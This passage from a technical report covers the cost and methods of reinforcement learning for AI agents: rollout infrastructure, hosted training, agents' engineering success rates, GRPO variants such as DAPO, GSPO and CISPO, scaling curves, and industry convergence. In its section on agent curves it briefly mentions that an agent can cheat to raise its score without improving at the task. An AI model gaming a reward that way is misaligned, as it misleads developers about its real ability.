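The generating chips also need a fresh copy of the model after every update, or every few. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes in 16-bit form, and sending it over a connection of 100 gigabits per second takes 160 seconds. But many RL updates are so small that most parameters round back to their old values, so only the changed ones need to be sent. If, say, 2 per cent changed and each took five bytes to send, including its position in the model, the transfer would shrink to 100 gigabytes and take eight seconds. This helps most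 when the training and generating chips are in different data centres, because connections inside a cluster are much faster and a full copy may take little time.

### What a firm can use instead of building its own

Several groups give away software that handles all of this. Many maintainers of OpenRLHF, an early project, later built newer programs such as verl and slime. Prime Intellect publishes prime-rl, and NVIDIA publishes NeMo RL. A firm that adopts one of these gets asynchronous training, connections to sandboxes, and support for models spread across hundreds of chips without writing any of it.

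Training an agent still takes people who understand the software. Chen and colleagues praise prime-rl as lean and up to date, yet they spent a lot of time recompiling one component because they couldn't work out why the installer kept removing it. Many of their runs failed because of problems with Prime Intellect's sandboxes, often late in the run and for reasons that a check at the start could have caught, such as a lack of credit. They learned mostly by trial and error how slime's asynchronous modes differed, because there was little about them in the documentation. They had direct help from slime's main developer and from Prime Intellect. An ordinary firm would probably get less help and so lose more time.

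Hosted training removes more of the work. With a service such as Thinking Machines' Tinker, the customer supplies the tasks and training settings, and the provider runs the chips. Chen and colleagues judge Tinker to be more cost-efficient than a system like the ones they ran themselves. One likely reason is that a provider can lend one customer's idle chips to another. The 128 chips that updated the model in the GLM-5 run were busy only 26 per cent of the time, so a provider that filled every gap could have done the same updates with about 33. Customers would save less than this suggests, because no provider fills every gap and the provider also has to make a profit.

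But hosting wouldn't have made the tasks in that run any harder. If the model learns nothing from 55 per cent of a firm's problems, the firm needs about 2.2 times as many rollouts to get the same number of useful ones, even on a hosted service. Will Brown's price of about $50,000 for a large run is also for GLM-5. If that price is for a run with well-chosen tasks, a firm with 55 per cent unhelpful tasks could pay around $110,000 for the same amount of learning.

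Even with these options, Cursor built a lot itself for Composer 2. It started from Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and paid Fireworks to run the rollouts. No supplier could easily have made the training environment, because it copies Cursor's own product. More surprisingly, Cursor's engineers also wrote the chip code and the rollout scheduler, which many other companies need too. Cursor evidently thought it could improve on the available software enough to justify its engineers' time. A firm with a much smaller run would gain less, because the same engineering would save it fewer GPU-hours.

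### How much of the engineering AI can do

AI agents have taken over a lot of routine engineering at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, the company's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Agents are especially good at fixing problems with its research systems. Several teams that used to hold sessions to help colleagues with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. Chen and colleagues had many runs fail because of problems like these, so agents could help newcomers a great deal.

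Coding agents' success varies widely by type of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's November figures. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without human help in an estimated 79 per cent of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25 per cent of tasks that involved writing code to run and serve models. For tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, the overall success rate rose from 13 per cent in March to 35 per cent in October. Some of the rise may have come from researchers learning which tasks to give to agents.

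The difference between success rates of 25 and 79 per cent matters more than it may seem, because somebody has to check the agent's work. Suppose a task would take an engineer three hours, checking the agent's result takes half an hour, and a failed attempt is useless. Handing the task over then saves the engineer an average of almost two hours at a success rate of 79 per cent, but only 15 minutes at 25 per cent.

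Agents are therefore weak in an area where RL badly needs better engineering. Generating rollouts, which depends on the software that runs the model, held back all the runs that Chen and colleagues describe. With a success rate of 25 per cent, agents can still help with such code if an engineer corrects them, but they can't yet replace the engineer who knows how that software works.

Better models help people speed up training. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave people eight hours of working time to speed up a program that further trains an existing model, and randomly assigned each person one of two Anthropic models. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports that those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with the older Opus 4.6 got in eight, a 1.8-fold gain from changing only the model. This was a pilot with a single task,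 and a program's running time is unusually easy to measure, so the gain on messier engineering could well be smaller.

Some evidence also suggests faster progress across a whole company. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models have been improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate, and that help from AI probably explains most of the speedup. An experiment could more cleanly separate AI's help from other changes at Anthropic, such as its much larger computing budget.

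### What the AI itself costs

In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay, up from just over $600 in mid-August. The researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth a day. Over 250 working days a year, the median comes to $600,000, more than many engineers earn.

OpenAI pays less than full price to run its own models. If its margins are 70 to 85 per cent, like those estimated for Anthropic, the median researcher's AI use would cost it $360 to $720 a day. A firm that doesn't make its own models has to pay full price. The companies that sell the best agents can therefore automate their engineering more cheaply than companies trying to catch up, unless the companies behind use cheaper models.

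OpenAI's researchers seem to think the agents are worth the money. When a survey asked a hypothetical question about what they would give up to keep the agents, the median respondent would have given up 30 per cent of their team's computing or 40 per cent of its staff. The answers are a weak guide to the agents' value, since nobody had to make the trade, but they fit with how quickly use has grown. The Rundown AI reports that researchers still criticise the agents' judgement about research and complain of "AI slop".

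### Can AI choose the experiments?

Since most research compute goes to work other than final runs, choosing better experiments could save more compute than writing better code. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured skill at choosing experiments separately from coding. AI models and 24 human experts worked on open-ended research problems, such as choosing pretraining data. Each researcher, human or AI, described experiments in words, and the same coding agent ran them on one H100 chip for up to 40 hours in total. A model that needs 20 GPU-hours to reach a score that the best expert reached in 40 counts as twice as efficient.

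Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt at each problem, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, while the experts' cost $9,123, mostly in pay. The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, so newer models have improved mostly by reaching a good result sooner.

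The chip accounted for at most $100 of the $282, so the AI cost more than the computing it directed. The AI's own cost would matter less in larger experiments. At the same price per chip, a run on 256 chips costs $640 an hour, and the remaining $182 would pay for 17 minutes of it.

If a company could get the full 2.3-fold gain on everything except its final runs, it could save a great deal. OpenAI's research compute for 2024 would have fallen by about half, with the same final runs. But three features of the test make a saving that large unlikely:

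- The problems were small and came with a quick, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score on four problems, the efficiency of the older Opus 5.0 fell by about half. If Opus 5.5 lost as much, the saving in the OpenAI example would shrink to about 12 per cent. With only four problems, the size of the drop is very uncertain.
- Models were worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from luck. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and then ignored any gain smaller than that. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. A company that made this mistake could build a lucky result into a final run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars.
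- None of the 540 AI solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a new component that wasn't already in the literature. The human solutions didn't either, so the test shows no human advantage here. It does suggest that AI is so far better at finding good combinations of known methods than at inventing new ones, which is more useful to a follower than to a leader.

A leading company would probably spend any saving on more experiments. OpenAI ran a record number of experiments per researcher in August, helped by agents and a larger supply of chips. The company expects computing power to become a tighter limit as agents remove other limits.

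A small firm that only wants to reach a known level of ability is more likely to keep the savings. It can rent Opus 5.5 to suggest settings, run experiments and watch for failures, which would have required a specialist a year earlier. The model will do this best if the firm can give it a quick and reliable score to improve. The firm can download bug-fixing tasks that come with such a score, but for work such as drafting contracts or planning deliveries, it may have to pay experts to build graders before either the agent in training or Opus 5.5 can make much progress.

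## How does the common reinforcement learning recipe work, and are its results predictable?

In the common recipe, the model attempts each task several times, and training makes the choices in the better attempts more likely. The results are fairly predictable for maths problems, where a developer can forecast the score the model would reach with about twice the computing already used. Forecasts for coding and planning are less reliable, and the largest study of predictability didn't train agents. Good forecasts make reinforcement learning cheaper because a company can compare methods with short runs and stop a long run when more training would add little.

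### Scoring attempts against each other

Most published recipes build on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second model to predict how well an attempt will score and rewards the main model for beating the prediction. The second model is usually about as large as the first, so it takes a lot of extra memory and computing. As DeepSeek explains in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), GRPO does without it and compares each attempt with the average of its group:

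advantage = (score − mean score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose four attempts to fix a bug score 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The passing attempt has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or 1.73, and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. Training then raises the probability of every token in the passing attempt and lowers the probability of every token in the failures, weighting each failure a third as heavily as the pass.

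Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so useful steps stand out only over many attempts, because they appear more often in those that pass.

Dividing by the standard deviation makes rare results count for more. If one attempt in 16 passes, its advantage is 3.87, but if eight pass, each has an advantage of only 1. If all 16 get the same score, every advantage is zero.

GRPO originally included a penalty for moving too far from the model that RL started with. Many later recipes drop it, because a model that is learning to reason at length has to change a lot.

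### Limiting how far one batch can move the model

Attempts are expensive to generate, so developers often split each batch into several parts and update the model after each one. After the first update, the model is no longer the one that wrote the attempts. GRPO corrects for this with a ratio for each token:

ratio = probability of the token under the current model / its probability under the model that wrote the attempt

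If the old model gave a token a 10 per cent probability and the current model gives it 11 per cent, the ratio is 1.1. The token counts 1.1 times as much because the current model would write it 1.1 times as often.

Old attempts become less useful for training as the model changes, so GRPO also limits the ratio, a step called clipping. With the usual setting of 0.2, training stops raising a token's probability in a good attempt once its ratio passes 1.2, and stops lowering it in a bad attempt once the ratio falls below 0.8. The token that started at 10 per cent can therefore rise to about 12 per cent before the model needs fresh attempts. The limit doesn't apply when a token's probability has moved the wrong way, so training can still correct it.

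### What DAPO changed

Researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University tried to reproduce DeepSeek's results with GRPO. *DAPO* (2025) reports that their first run scored 30 on the AIME 2024 maths competition, while DeepSeek had scored 47 with the same 32-billion-parameter starting model. The researchers suspected that DeepSeek's paper had left out important details. After they made several changes, their model scored 50 with half as many training steps as DeepSeek's.

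| Version of the recipe | Problem that the change addresses | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | – | 30 |
| Also ignores attempts cut off at the length limit | Sound reasoning lost marks just for being long | 36 |
| Also raises the upper ratio limit from 1.2 to 1.28 | Attempts at a problem became nearly identical | 38 |
| Also adds a penalty that grows near the length limit | Attempts grew too long | 41 |
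| Also gives every token equal weight | Tokens in long attempts counted for too little | 42 |
| Also replaces problems on which all attempts score the same | Parts of each batch taught the model nothing | 50 |

The higher ratio limit lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster. With a limit of 1.2, one batch can raise a token's probability from 1 per cent to only 1.2 per cent, while a token at 90 per cent effectively has no limit, since 1.2 times 90 is more than 100. Likely tokens therefore soon crowd out unlikely ones that might have led to a better solution. A token that reached the limit in every batch would take 22 batches to rise from 1 to 50 per cent with a limit of 1.2, and 16 with a limit of 1.28.

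The change in token weights corrects a side effect of GRPO's averaging. GRPO averages over the tokens in each attempt and then over the attempts, so a token in a 10,000-token attempt counts a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token attempt. As a result, the model learns little from good long attempts and is penalized only lightly for long attempts full of gibberish. Weighting all tokens equally added only one point to the score but made training more stable.

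The largest gain, eight points, came from replacing problems on which every attempt passed or every attempt failed. The software keeps generating attempts until the batch contains only problems with mixed results. Each update takes more attempts, but the model reached the same score sooner. The researchers added the changes one after another, so some of the eight points may depend on the earlier changes.

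These changes added 20 points to the score without altering the basic idea of GRPO, so two companies that both say they use GRPO may have very different recipes and results.

### What GSPO and CISPO changed

Alibaba's Qwen team had a more serious problem. Large models sometimes collapsed during training and never recovered, even when the engineers went back to an earlier copy and changed the settings. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to GRPO's token ratios. The ratios are a kind of correction that works when averaged over many samples, but GRPO has only one sample of each token in its particular context. Each ratio therefore adds noise, which builds up over a long attempt.

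The noise is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters, called experts, for each token. In a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, each update changed about 10 per cent of the experts used for the same text. Token probabilities could then jump even though the model's general ability hadn't changed. The team had earlier dealt with this by recording which experts the old model used and making the new one reuse them, but this took extra memory and communication between chips.

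Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) uses one ratio for the whole attempt, the geometric mean of its token ratios. Suppose an attempt has four tokens with ratios of 2, 0.5, 1 and 1. Without clipping, GRPO would give the first token four times the weight of the second. GSPO takes the fourth root of 2 × 0.5 × 1 × 1, which is 1, and gives all four tokens that weight. This average varies much less than the ratios of single tokens, so GSPO's clipping limits are much tighter. Zheng and colleagues set them at 0.9997 and 1.0004.

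GSPO discards an entire attempt when it passes the limit. It discarded about 100 times as many tokens as GRPO but learned faster, which suggests that much of what GRPO learned from was noise. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) later found that GSPO worked about as well without weighting attempts by the ratio, so the benefit may come mainly from the clipping. Alibaba used GSPO for its Qwen3 models. *ACLArena* (2026) uses it for agents, whose long attempts allow more token-level noise to build up.

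MiniMax designed CISPO to keep the rare words that the usual limits discard. *MiniMax-M1* reports that training made 16 rounds of updates from each batch, and that a rare word that exceeded its limit after the first round contributed nothing to the later ones. Raising the limit, as DAPO does, didn't help enough.

Suppose CISPO caps a token's weight at 5. A token with a ratio of 1.5 gets a weight of 1.5, whereas GRPO would have ignored it in a good attempt. A token with a ratio of 9 gets a weight of 5. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the cap as a trade-off between bias and variance. It makes the correction slightly wrong for tokens whose probability has changed a lot, but it prevents a few of them from dominating an update.

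MiniMax has since adapted CISPO for agents. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) treats each step an agent takes, together with what it had seen up to then, as a separate training example. CISPO was still a standard baseline in November 2026, when *Regularized Score Centering* (2026) used it for comparison. It doesn't fully prevent instability, though. *DISPO* (Karaman, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) reports that CISPO learns quickly but can collapse in longer training.

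### Fitting a curve to RL

Each of these methods came with an experiment in which it beat an earlier one, usually at a single scale. Such a comparison can't show which method would do best with ten times as much computing. For pretraining, developers have long had scaling laws, formulas that forecast the results of a large run from smaller ones. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues tried to develop similar formulas for RL in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). They did most of the work at Meta and used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on NVIDIA's GB200 chips.

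They held back 1,000 problems from a collection of 53,000 maths problems and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the rest. After every 100 updates, the model attempted each held-back problem 16 times. They then fitted this formula to the average pass rates:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ)

*R*(*C*) is the pass rate after *C* GPU-hours, and *R*₀ is the pass rate at the start. *A* is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches but never exceeds. *C*_mid is the number of GPU-hours at which the pass rate is halfway between *R*₀ and *A*. *B* sets how steeply the curve rises around that point. Reaching 90 per cent of the possible gain takes nine times as many GPU-hours as reaching half of it if *B* is 1, and three times as many if *B* is 2.

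This gives an S-shaped curve, called a sigmoid, when plotted against the logarithm of the amount of computing. The curve may have this shape because, under GRPO, the model learns only from groups with mixed results, which are most common when about half of the attempts pass.

Khatri and colleagues first tested individual design choices in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours. They combined the best ones into a recipe called ScaleRL, then removed one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours to check that each still helped. ScaleRL combines existing ideas. It uses CISPO and asynchronous training, interrupts reasoning that goes on too long, and permanently drops a problem once the model solves it at least 90 per cent of the time.

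In the largest test, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run closely predicted the scores over the next 50,000. Scores for Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, also followed a curve fitted to its first 16,000 GPU-hours until the run ended at 45,000.

### Working out a forecast

Khatri and colleagues published the fitted values for several runs, so we can compare two versions of the recipe. One used batches of 768 attempts and had a ceiling of 0.610, a *B* of 1.92 and a midpoint of 2,542 GPU-hours. The other, used for the 100,000-hour run, had batches of 2,048 attempts, a ceiling of 0.645, a *B* of 1.70 and a midpoint of 10,909 GPU-hours. The starting pass rate of 30 per cent used below is an assumption.

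For the larger batches at 50,000 GPU-hours, (10,909 / 50,000)^1.70 is 0.075, so the model has made 1 / 1.075, or 93 per cent, of its possible gain. Its pass rate is 0.30 + 0.93 × 0.345, or about 62 per cent. The same calculation gives the other figures:

| GPU-hours | Pass rate with batches of 768 | Pass rate with batches of 2,048 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 54% | 37% |
| 20,000 | 60% | 55% |
| 50,000 | 61% | 62% |
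| 100,000 | 61% | 64% |

A developer who compared only the two versions' scores at 5,000 GPU-hours would choose the smaller batches. That works for a short run, but the larger batches score higher in any run longer than about 38,000 GPU-hours. Fitting curves to the early scores can show this before the larger batches overtake the smaller ones, as long as those scores are enough to estimate both ceilings.

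The same figures show that the 100,000-hour test was easier than it sounds. The curve rises by only 1.6 percentage points between 50,000 and 100,000 GPU-hours, and would rise by only about 3 points even if the model had started from a score of zero. Khatri and colleagues put the margin of error for a ceiling at 2 points, so a forecast of no further progress would have done almost as well. The test is good evidence that the run stayed stable and that its scores were levelling off. Accurately predicting the final score from the first 5,000 GPU-hours, when most of the gain was still to come, would have been much stronger evidence that developers can forecast large improvements.

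Even so, the prediction depended heavily on the choice of formula. Khatri and colleagues also fitted a power law, the usual formula for pretraining, to the scores between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours. It predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem, but the run was levelling off at about 65 per cent.

### Ceilings and speed

Some choices in a recipe change the performance ceiling, while others mainly change how quickly the model approaches it. A choice that only speeds up training still saves money, but its advantage shrinks as the run gets longer. A higher ceiling matters more to a company that wants the best model and can afford a long run.

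Khatri and colleagues raised the estimated ceiling of an early version of their recipe from 0.52 to 0.61 by doing the arithmetic of the model's last layer in 32-bit precision on both the generating and updating chips. This layer turns the model's internal numbers into word probabilities, and most of the mismatch between the two sets of chips' probabilities arises there. MiniMax had already found that this small change brought the probabilities much closer together.

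Other ways of raising the ceiling take more computing. Letting the model write up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 raised the ceiling from 0.610 to 0.645, but moved the midpoint from 2,542 to 11,272 GPU-hours. Scout, a larger model, reached a ceiling of 0.710 and passed the small model's best performance with a sixth of the small model's RL computing. That comparison leaves out pretraining, so it doesn't show that Scout needed less computing overall.

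Adjusting how GRPO scales its advantages and penalising long answers each had little effect on the ceiling. Raising the number of attempts per problem from 8 to 32, with the total batch size fixed, made almost no difference. A more efficient form of asynchronous training mostly raised the speed, though Khatri and colleagues thought it might also raise the ceiling slightly.

Whether a choice changes the ceiling or mainly the speed of training can depend on the rest of the recipe. When the researchers removed the 32-bit fix from the finished ScaleRL recipe, the small model's ceiling barely changed, although the fix still helped Scout. Replacing CISPO with DAPO's formula lowered the ceiling a lot in the early tests, but in the finished recipe it mainly slowed training. One likely reason is that the improvements protect against some of the same errors, so the recipe can lose one and still work.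 The early tests were also short, which makes their estimated ceilings less certain. The gain from 0.52 to 0.61 came from adding the fix to one recipe, and a company with a different recipe might gain much less.

Robustness may be a better reason to prefer CISPO. Khatri and colleagues tried caps of 4, 5 and 8 and found little difference, whereas changing DAPO's upper limit changed the performance ceiling. GSPO also tolerated small changes, but only after they had found the right scale, because the limits Alibaba published were about ten times too tight for their model. Several GSPO runs also suddenly got worse partway through. Restarting from an earlier copy rescued the 8-billion-parameter model but not Scout. Zheng and colleagues had presented stability as GSPO's main advantage, so a method that works well at one company can fail at another.

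### Warning signs of a failed run

A forecast is useful only if the run doesn't collapse. Khatri and colleagues' early baseline became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and a version based on DeepSeek's recipe did so after about 6,000. In both, a growing share of attempts hit the length limit before finishing. With batches of 768, training usually broke down once 10 to 15 per cent of attempts were cut off. In the ScaleRL runs on the small model, that share stayed below 5 per cent for more than 90 per cent of training.

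The variety of the model's answers was a less reliable guide to performance. In ScaleRL, the runs with batches of 768 and 2,048 lost variety at almost the same rate, even though the larger batches led to much better results on AIME. Many researchers treat a fall in variety as a sign of trouble, and DAPO raised the upper ratio limit partly to preserve variety.

The share of cut-off attempts may also be a useful warning sign when training agents. *ACLArena* shows that this share grows when RL starts on a search agent that has not first learned from examples, and that the agent also makes formatting errors. A company can easily track both during a run without knowing the ceiling.

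### How far the results carry over

ScaleRL's curves describe one model learning from one set of problems. The training run repeated those problems many times, while Cursor never trained Composer 2 on the same task twice. New and harder problems could change the 0.645 ceiling, so it is not a limit on what RL can achieve with that model.

The held-back problems also came from the same collection as the training problems. In some runs with small batches, the pass rate on the held-back problems kept rising after progress on other tests had stalled. A developer who watched only that pass rate would have kept training for improvements that didn't carry over to the other tests. In the larger runs, scores on AIME rose along with the pass rate.

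Khatri and colleagues also trained the small model on maths and code together, and each subject followed its own curve. The code curve reached its midpoint earlier, at 1,675 GPU-hours compared with 2,896 for maths, but rose much less steeply. By the fitted values, the model reached 90 per cent of its gain in maths at about 8,500 GPU-hours and in code at about 12,600, so the midpoint alone does not show which subject will finish first.

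A year later, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a more demanding test in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, once on 48,000 maths problems and once with 5,000 coding problems added. They fitted curves to the first 200 updates, then continued training to 350, using nearly twice as much computing in total. They measured progress on public benchmarks, including some in subjects the model hadn't trained on.

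The forecasts for maths and the average score were reliable over this range, but those for coding and planning were noisier. Khatri and colleagues' extrapolations covered a similar or slightly larger range, so neither study offers much support for forecasting a run ten times as long as the one completed.

Cheng and colleagues compared the sigmoid with a simpler formula in which every doubling of computing adds the same number of points. Both fitted the first 200 updates well, but their predictions differed. For the run on maths and code, the sigmoid predicted a ceiling of 46.6 on AIME 2024, and the model had already reached 46.2. The simpler formula predicted about 6.6 more points for each doubling. Progress levelled off, so the sigmoid was closer. In the run on maths alone, however, the simpler formula gave better forecasts, so a developer at update 200 would have had no good way to know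 which to trust.

The estimated ceiling for coding was even less certain. On LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, the model trained on maths and code had improved from 29.4 to 36.7 by update 200. The fitted ceiling was 48.5 when Cheng and colleagues measured computing in GPU-hours, but 38.0 when they counted updates. Most of the possible gain was still to come if the first estimate was right, but little was left if the second was.

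### What the curves miss about agents

RL that raises a model's maths score can also make it worse at other tasks. After RL on maths, Cheng and colleagues' Qwen model fell from 30.9 to 22.7 per cent on a test of calling tools correctly. In one example, the original model made a single correct call for facts about axolotls. The trained model made the same call, then invented further exchanges and repeated the call, which made its answer wrong. A Google Gemma model trained on the same maths problems improved from 43.3 to 52.6 per cent on the test. A maths curve therefore can't replace a tool-use curve, and one model's tool-use curve may not apply to another model.

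How much RL can improve an agent may also depend heavily on the starting model. Cheng and colleagues compared a model's answers to 240 questions before and after RL, sampling 16 answers per question each time. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13 per cent of the trained model's answers used a strategy that hadn't appeared among the original 16, though the original model might have used it in a larger sample. RL seems to work largely by making good existing strategies more common. If that is also true of agents, a company whose RL gains have levelled off may benefit more from a better starting model than from further RL.

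Their paper also offers a mathematical explanation of the curves. It models RL as shifting probability towards strategies that work, and shows that both formulas approximate this process over a limited range. The proof relies on strong simplifying assumptions, such as a single training problem, and doesn't justify forecasts far outside that range.

Khatri and colleagues leave agents that work over many turns to future research. Meta has reported that training scores for its Muse Spark model rose by a similar amount each time the number of RL steps grew by the same factor, which suggests that large developers see regular curves too. But training scores don't show how well a model will handle new tasks.

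Curves for agents will probably be noisier than curves fitted to maths problems. An agent's attempts can become much longer during a run, as they did in SemiAnalysis's GLM-5 run, so a curve based on the number of updates will underestimate the cost of further progress. Sandboxes can fail for reasons unrelated to the model's ability, and an agent that finds a way to cheat can raise its score without getting better at the task. These complications don't affect the maths curves, though they don't make forecasting impossible for agents.

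### What a good forecast saves

When results are predictable, comparing methods takes less compute. Suppose a company wants to choose between eight recipes for a run of 100,000 GPU-hours. Testing all eight at full length would take 800,000 GPU-hours. If runs of 16,000 GPU-hours are long enough to estimate the curves, the tests would take only 128,000, saving enough for more than six full runs. This matters a great deal at a company like OpenAI, which spends far more on other research computing than on final runs.

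Large runs would also fail less often. On the 80 chips that Khatri and colleagues used, a run of 100,000 GPU-hours takes about 52 days. If 30 per cent of such runs collapsed near the end and had to start again, a successful one would take an average of 143,000 GPU-hours. Cutting the failure rate to 5 per cent would reduce the average to 105,000. A curve can help even when it can't predict the final score, because engineers who see a run fall well below it have a reason to stop and look for a fault.

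A company can also use a reliable curve to decide when to stop a healthy run. In the example with larger batches, stopping at 50,000 GPU-hours would halve the bill and give up only 1.6 percentage points. A company that sells the best model available might still pay for those points, but one that only needs an agent to handle its own invoices probably wouldn't.

The savings will be largest for companies that train often and at large scale. The fit for the 100,000-hour run relied on about 75 measurements. Will Brown's $50,000 agent run makes only a thousand updates, which would give ten measurements at the same interval. An ordinary firm could measure more often, but its curve would still cover a short stretch of training, like the LiveCodeBench curve whose estimated ceiling was either 38.0 or 48.5. The firm can copy ScaleRL's settings for free, and it may do better to spend its money on a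 few short trials with its own tasks than on estimating a ceiling.

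## What would show that industry has settled on a standard recipe?

Copying published settings is much safer in an industry that has settled on one way of doing things, because the settings are more likely to suit a firm's own model and tasks. The business scholars William Abernathy and James Utterback called such a standard a dominant design in *Patterns of Industrial Innovation* (1978). In a young industry, firms make very different versions of a product and change them often. Eventually most firms adopt one version, which usually combines features that several had already tried, and competition shifts to cost and quality. One of their examples was the Douglas DC-3, an airliner from the 1930s. For about two decades, until jets arrived, manufacturers refined its design instead of replacing it, and the cost of flying a passenger one mile fell by another half.

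If RL for agents had a dominant design, six things should be true, and each of them could turn out to be false.

| Expected finding | Evidence for a settled recipe | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Developers use the same components | New reports adopt a component without having to defend it | Reports from the same year make different choices and argue for them |
| Swapping one component for a rival changes little | The difference is no larger than between two identical runs | One choice collapses where another works |
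| Settings carry over | A new model or type of task needs little new tuning | Published settings fail elsewhere |
| Firms share software and interfaces | An environment built for one training program runs in the others | Each developer maintains its own |
| New work cuts costs | Papers keep the method and make it faster | Developers replace whole stages |
| Results vary less between firms | Firms that start from the same model get similar scores | Their scores differ widely |

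So far, developers have settled on the outline of a recipe but not on the details that decide whether a long run succeeds.

### Do developers use the same components?

Developers' own technical reports are the best evidence. Z.ai's *GLM-5* (2026), *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* all cover agents. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a trillion-parameter reasoning model trained at Ant Group and several universities and tested on maths.

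| Report | Objective | Old or interrupted rollouts | Graders | Role of distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *GLM-5* | GRPO for reasoning; score minus group average for agents | Drops a rollout if the model version that began it is too old | Tests, rules, reward models and language-model judges | Last stage, to recover skills lost during RL |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | GRPO | Saves every token so that interrupted rollouts can resume | Rules and tests; the model itself judges work they can't check | Merges more than ten specialist models, in place of a mixed RL stage |
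| *Nemotron 3 Super* and *Ultra* | Asynchronous GRPO | Updates the model in the middle of rollouts (Super) | Tests for software tasks, automatic checks for others | Two rounds with specialist teachers (Ultra) |
| Tang and colleagues | CISPO | Keeps every token but caps its weight at 5 | Exact matching at first, a language model later | Midway, retrains the original model on its own shortest correct answers |

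The developers in the table all follow the same outline. Each has the model attempt every task several times, compares the scores, relies mostly on automatic graders and uses some kind of distillation. MiniMax's M2 models and Alibaba's Qwen3 fit this outline too, although MiniMax uses CISPO and Alibaba used GSPO.

Moonshot's Kimi models look like an exception. In its 2025 reports on Kimi k1.5 and Kimi K2, Moonshot describes a squared loss. For each attempt, training tries to make this number small:

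(score − group average − τ × log ratio)²

The ratio compares the current model with the one that wrote the attempt, as in GRPO, but over the whole attempt. The constant τ scales the log of this ratio. At the first update the two models are identical, so the log ratio is zero and the size of the adjustment depends only on the score minus the group average, which Z.ai also uses for its agents. As a good attempt becomes more likely, the log ratio grows, and the adjustment reaches zero when τ times the log ratio equals the score minus the group average. The squared loss therefore restrains the model gradually, whereas GRPO uses a fixed limit, but the method still follows the same outline.

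Some developers now treat parts of the recipe as settled. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the software company JetBrains, describes several changes to GRPO as standard among recent open systems, including giving every token equal weight and no longer dividing by the standard deviation of the scores. It also reports that large open systems have "converged" on leaving out the penalty for moving too far from the starting model. One would expect such statements in an industry with a dominant design.

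### Where the details differ

Other reports from the same year contradict parts of that description. GLM-5's formula for reasoning still averages over the tokens in each attempt and divides by the standard deviation, as the original GRPO did. Tang and colleagues first weighted every token equally to encourage longer reasoning, then switched to averaging within each attempt to keep the answers from growing even longer.

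Ant Group also tested the penalty that other developers leave out. Without it, the gap between the probabilities computed by the generating and training software kept widening until the reward crashed. With it, training stayed stable. Ant Group dropped the penalty after it had retrained the model on the model's own shortened answers and narrowed the gap. Z.ai dropped the penalty from GLM-5's reasoning stage without reporting such a crash, but GLM-5 had already learned from examples, while Ant Group's model started RL straight after pretraining. If a firm also started RL straight after pretraining and left out the penalty because other developers do, its training run could fail.

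Distillation is an even clearer case of companies using the same name for different methods. Z.ai and DeepSeek both have a student model generate attempts and learn from a teacher's probabilities for the words in them. Z.ai uses only the probabilities of the word the student wrote, while DeepSeek compares the probabilities of all the possible words. Suppose a student gives three possible next words probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, and the teacher gives them 30, 60 and 10. With Z.ai's method, the student scores log(0.3 / 0.6), or −0.69, if it writes the first word, +0.69 if it writes the second and zero if it writes the third. These scores average −0.21 over many samples, which is the score DeepSeek's method gives every time.

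DeepSeek says that the sampled version often makes training unstable. Z.ai used it anyway, with batches of 1,024 attempts, which should average out some of the noise. The sampled version also needs much less storage. DeepSeek's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so storing every probability for a 100,000-token rollout would take 25.6 gigabytes at two bytes each. DeepSeek avoids this by storing the teacher's last internal result for each token and recomputing the probabilities later. For a teacher the size of its largest model, that result has 7,168 numbers, so the same rollout takes about 1.4 gigabytes. But this requires software that many firms don't have. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the training tool SWIFT offers a compromise that compares only the teacher's most likely words, and lets users choose among three ways of measuring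 the difference.

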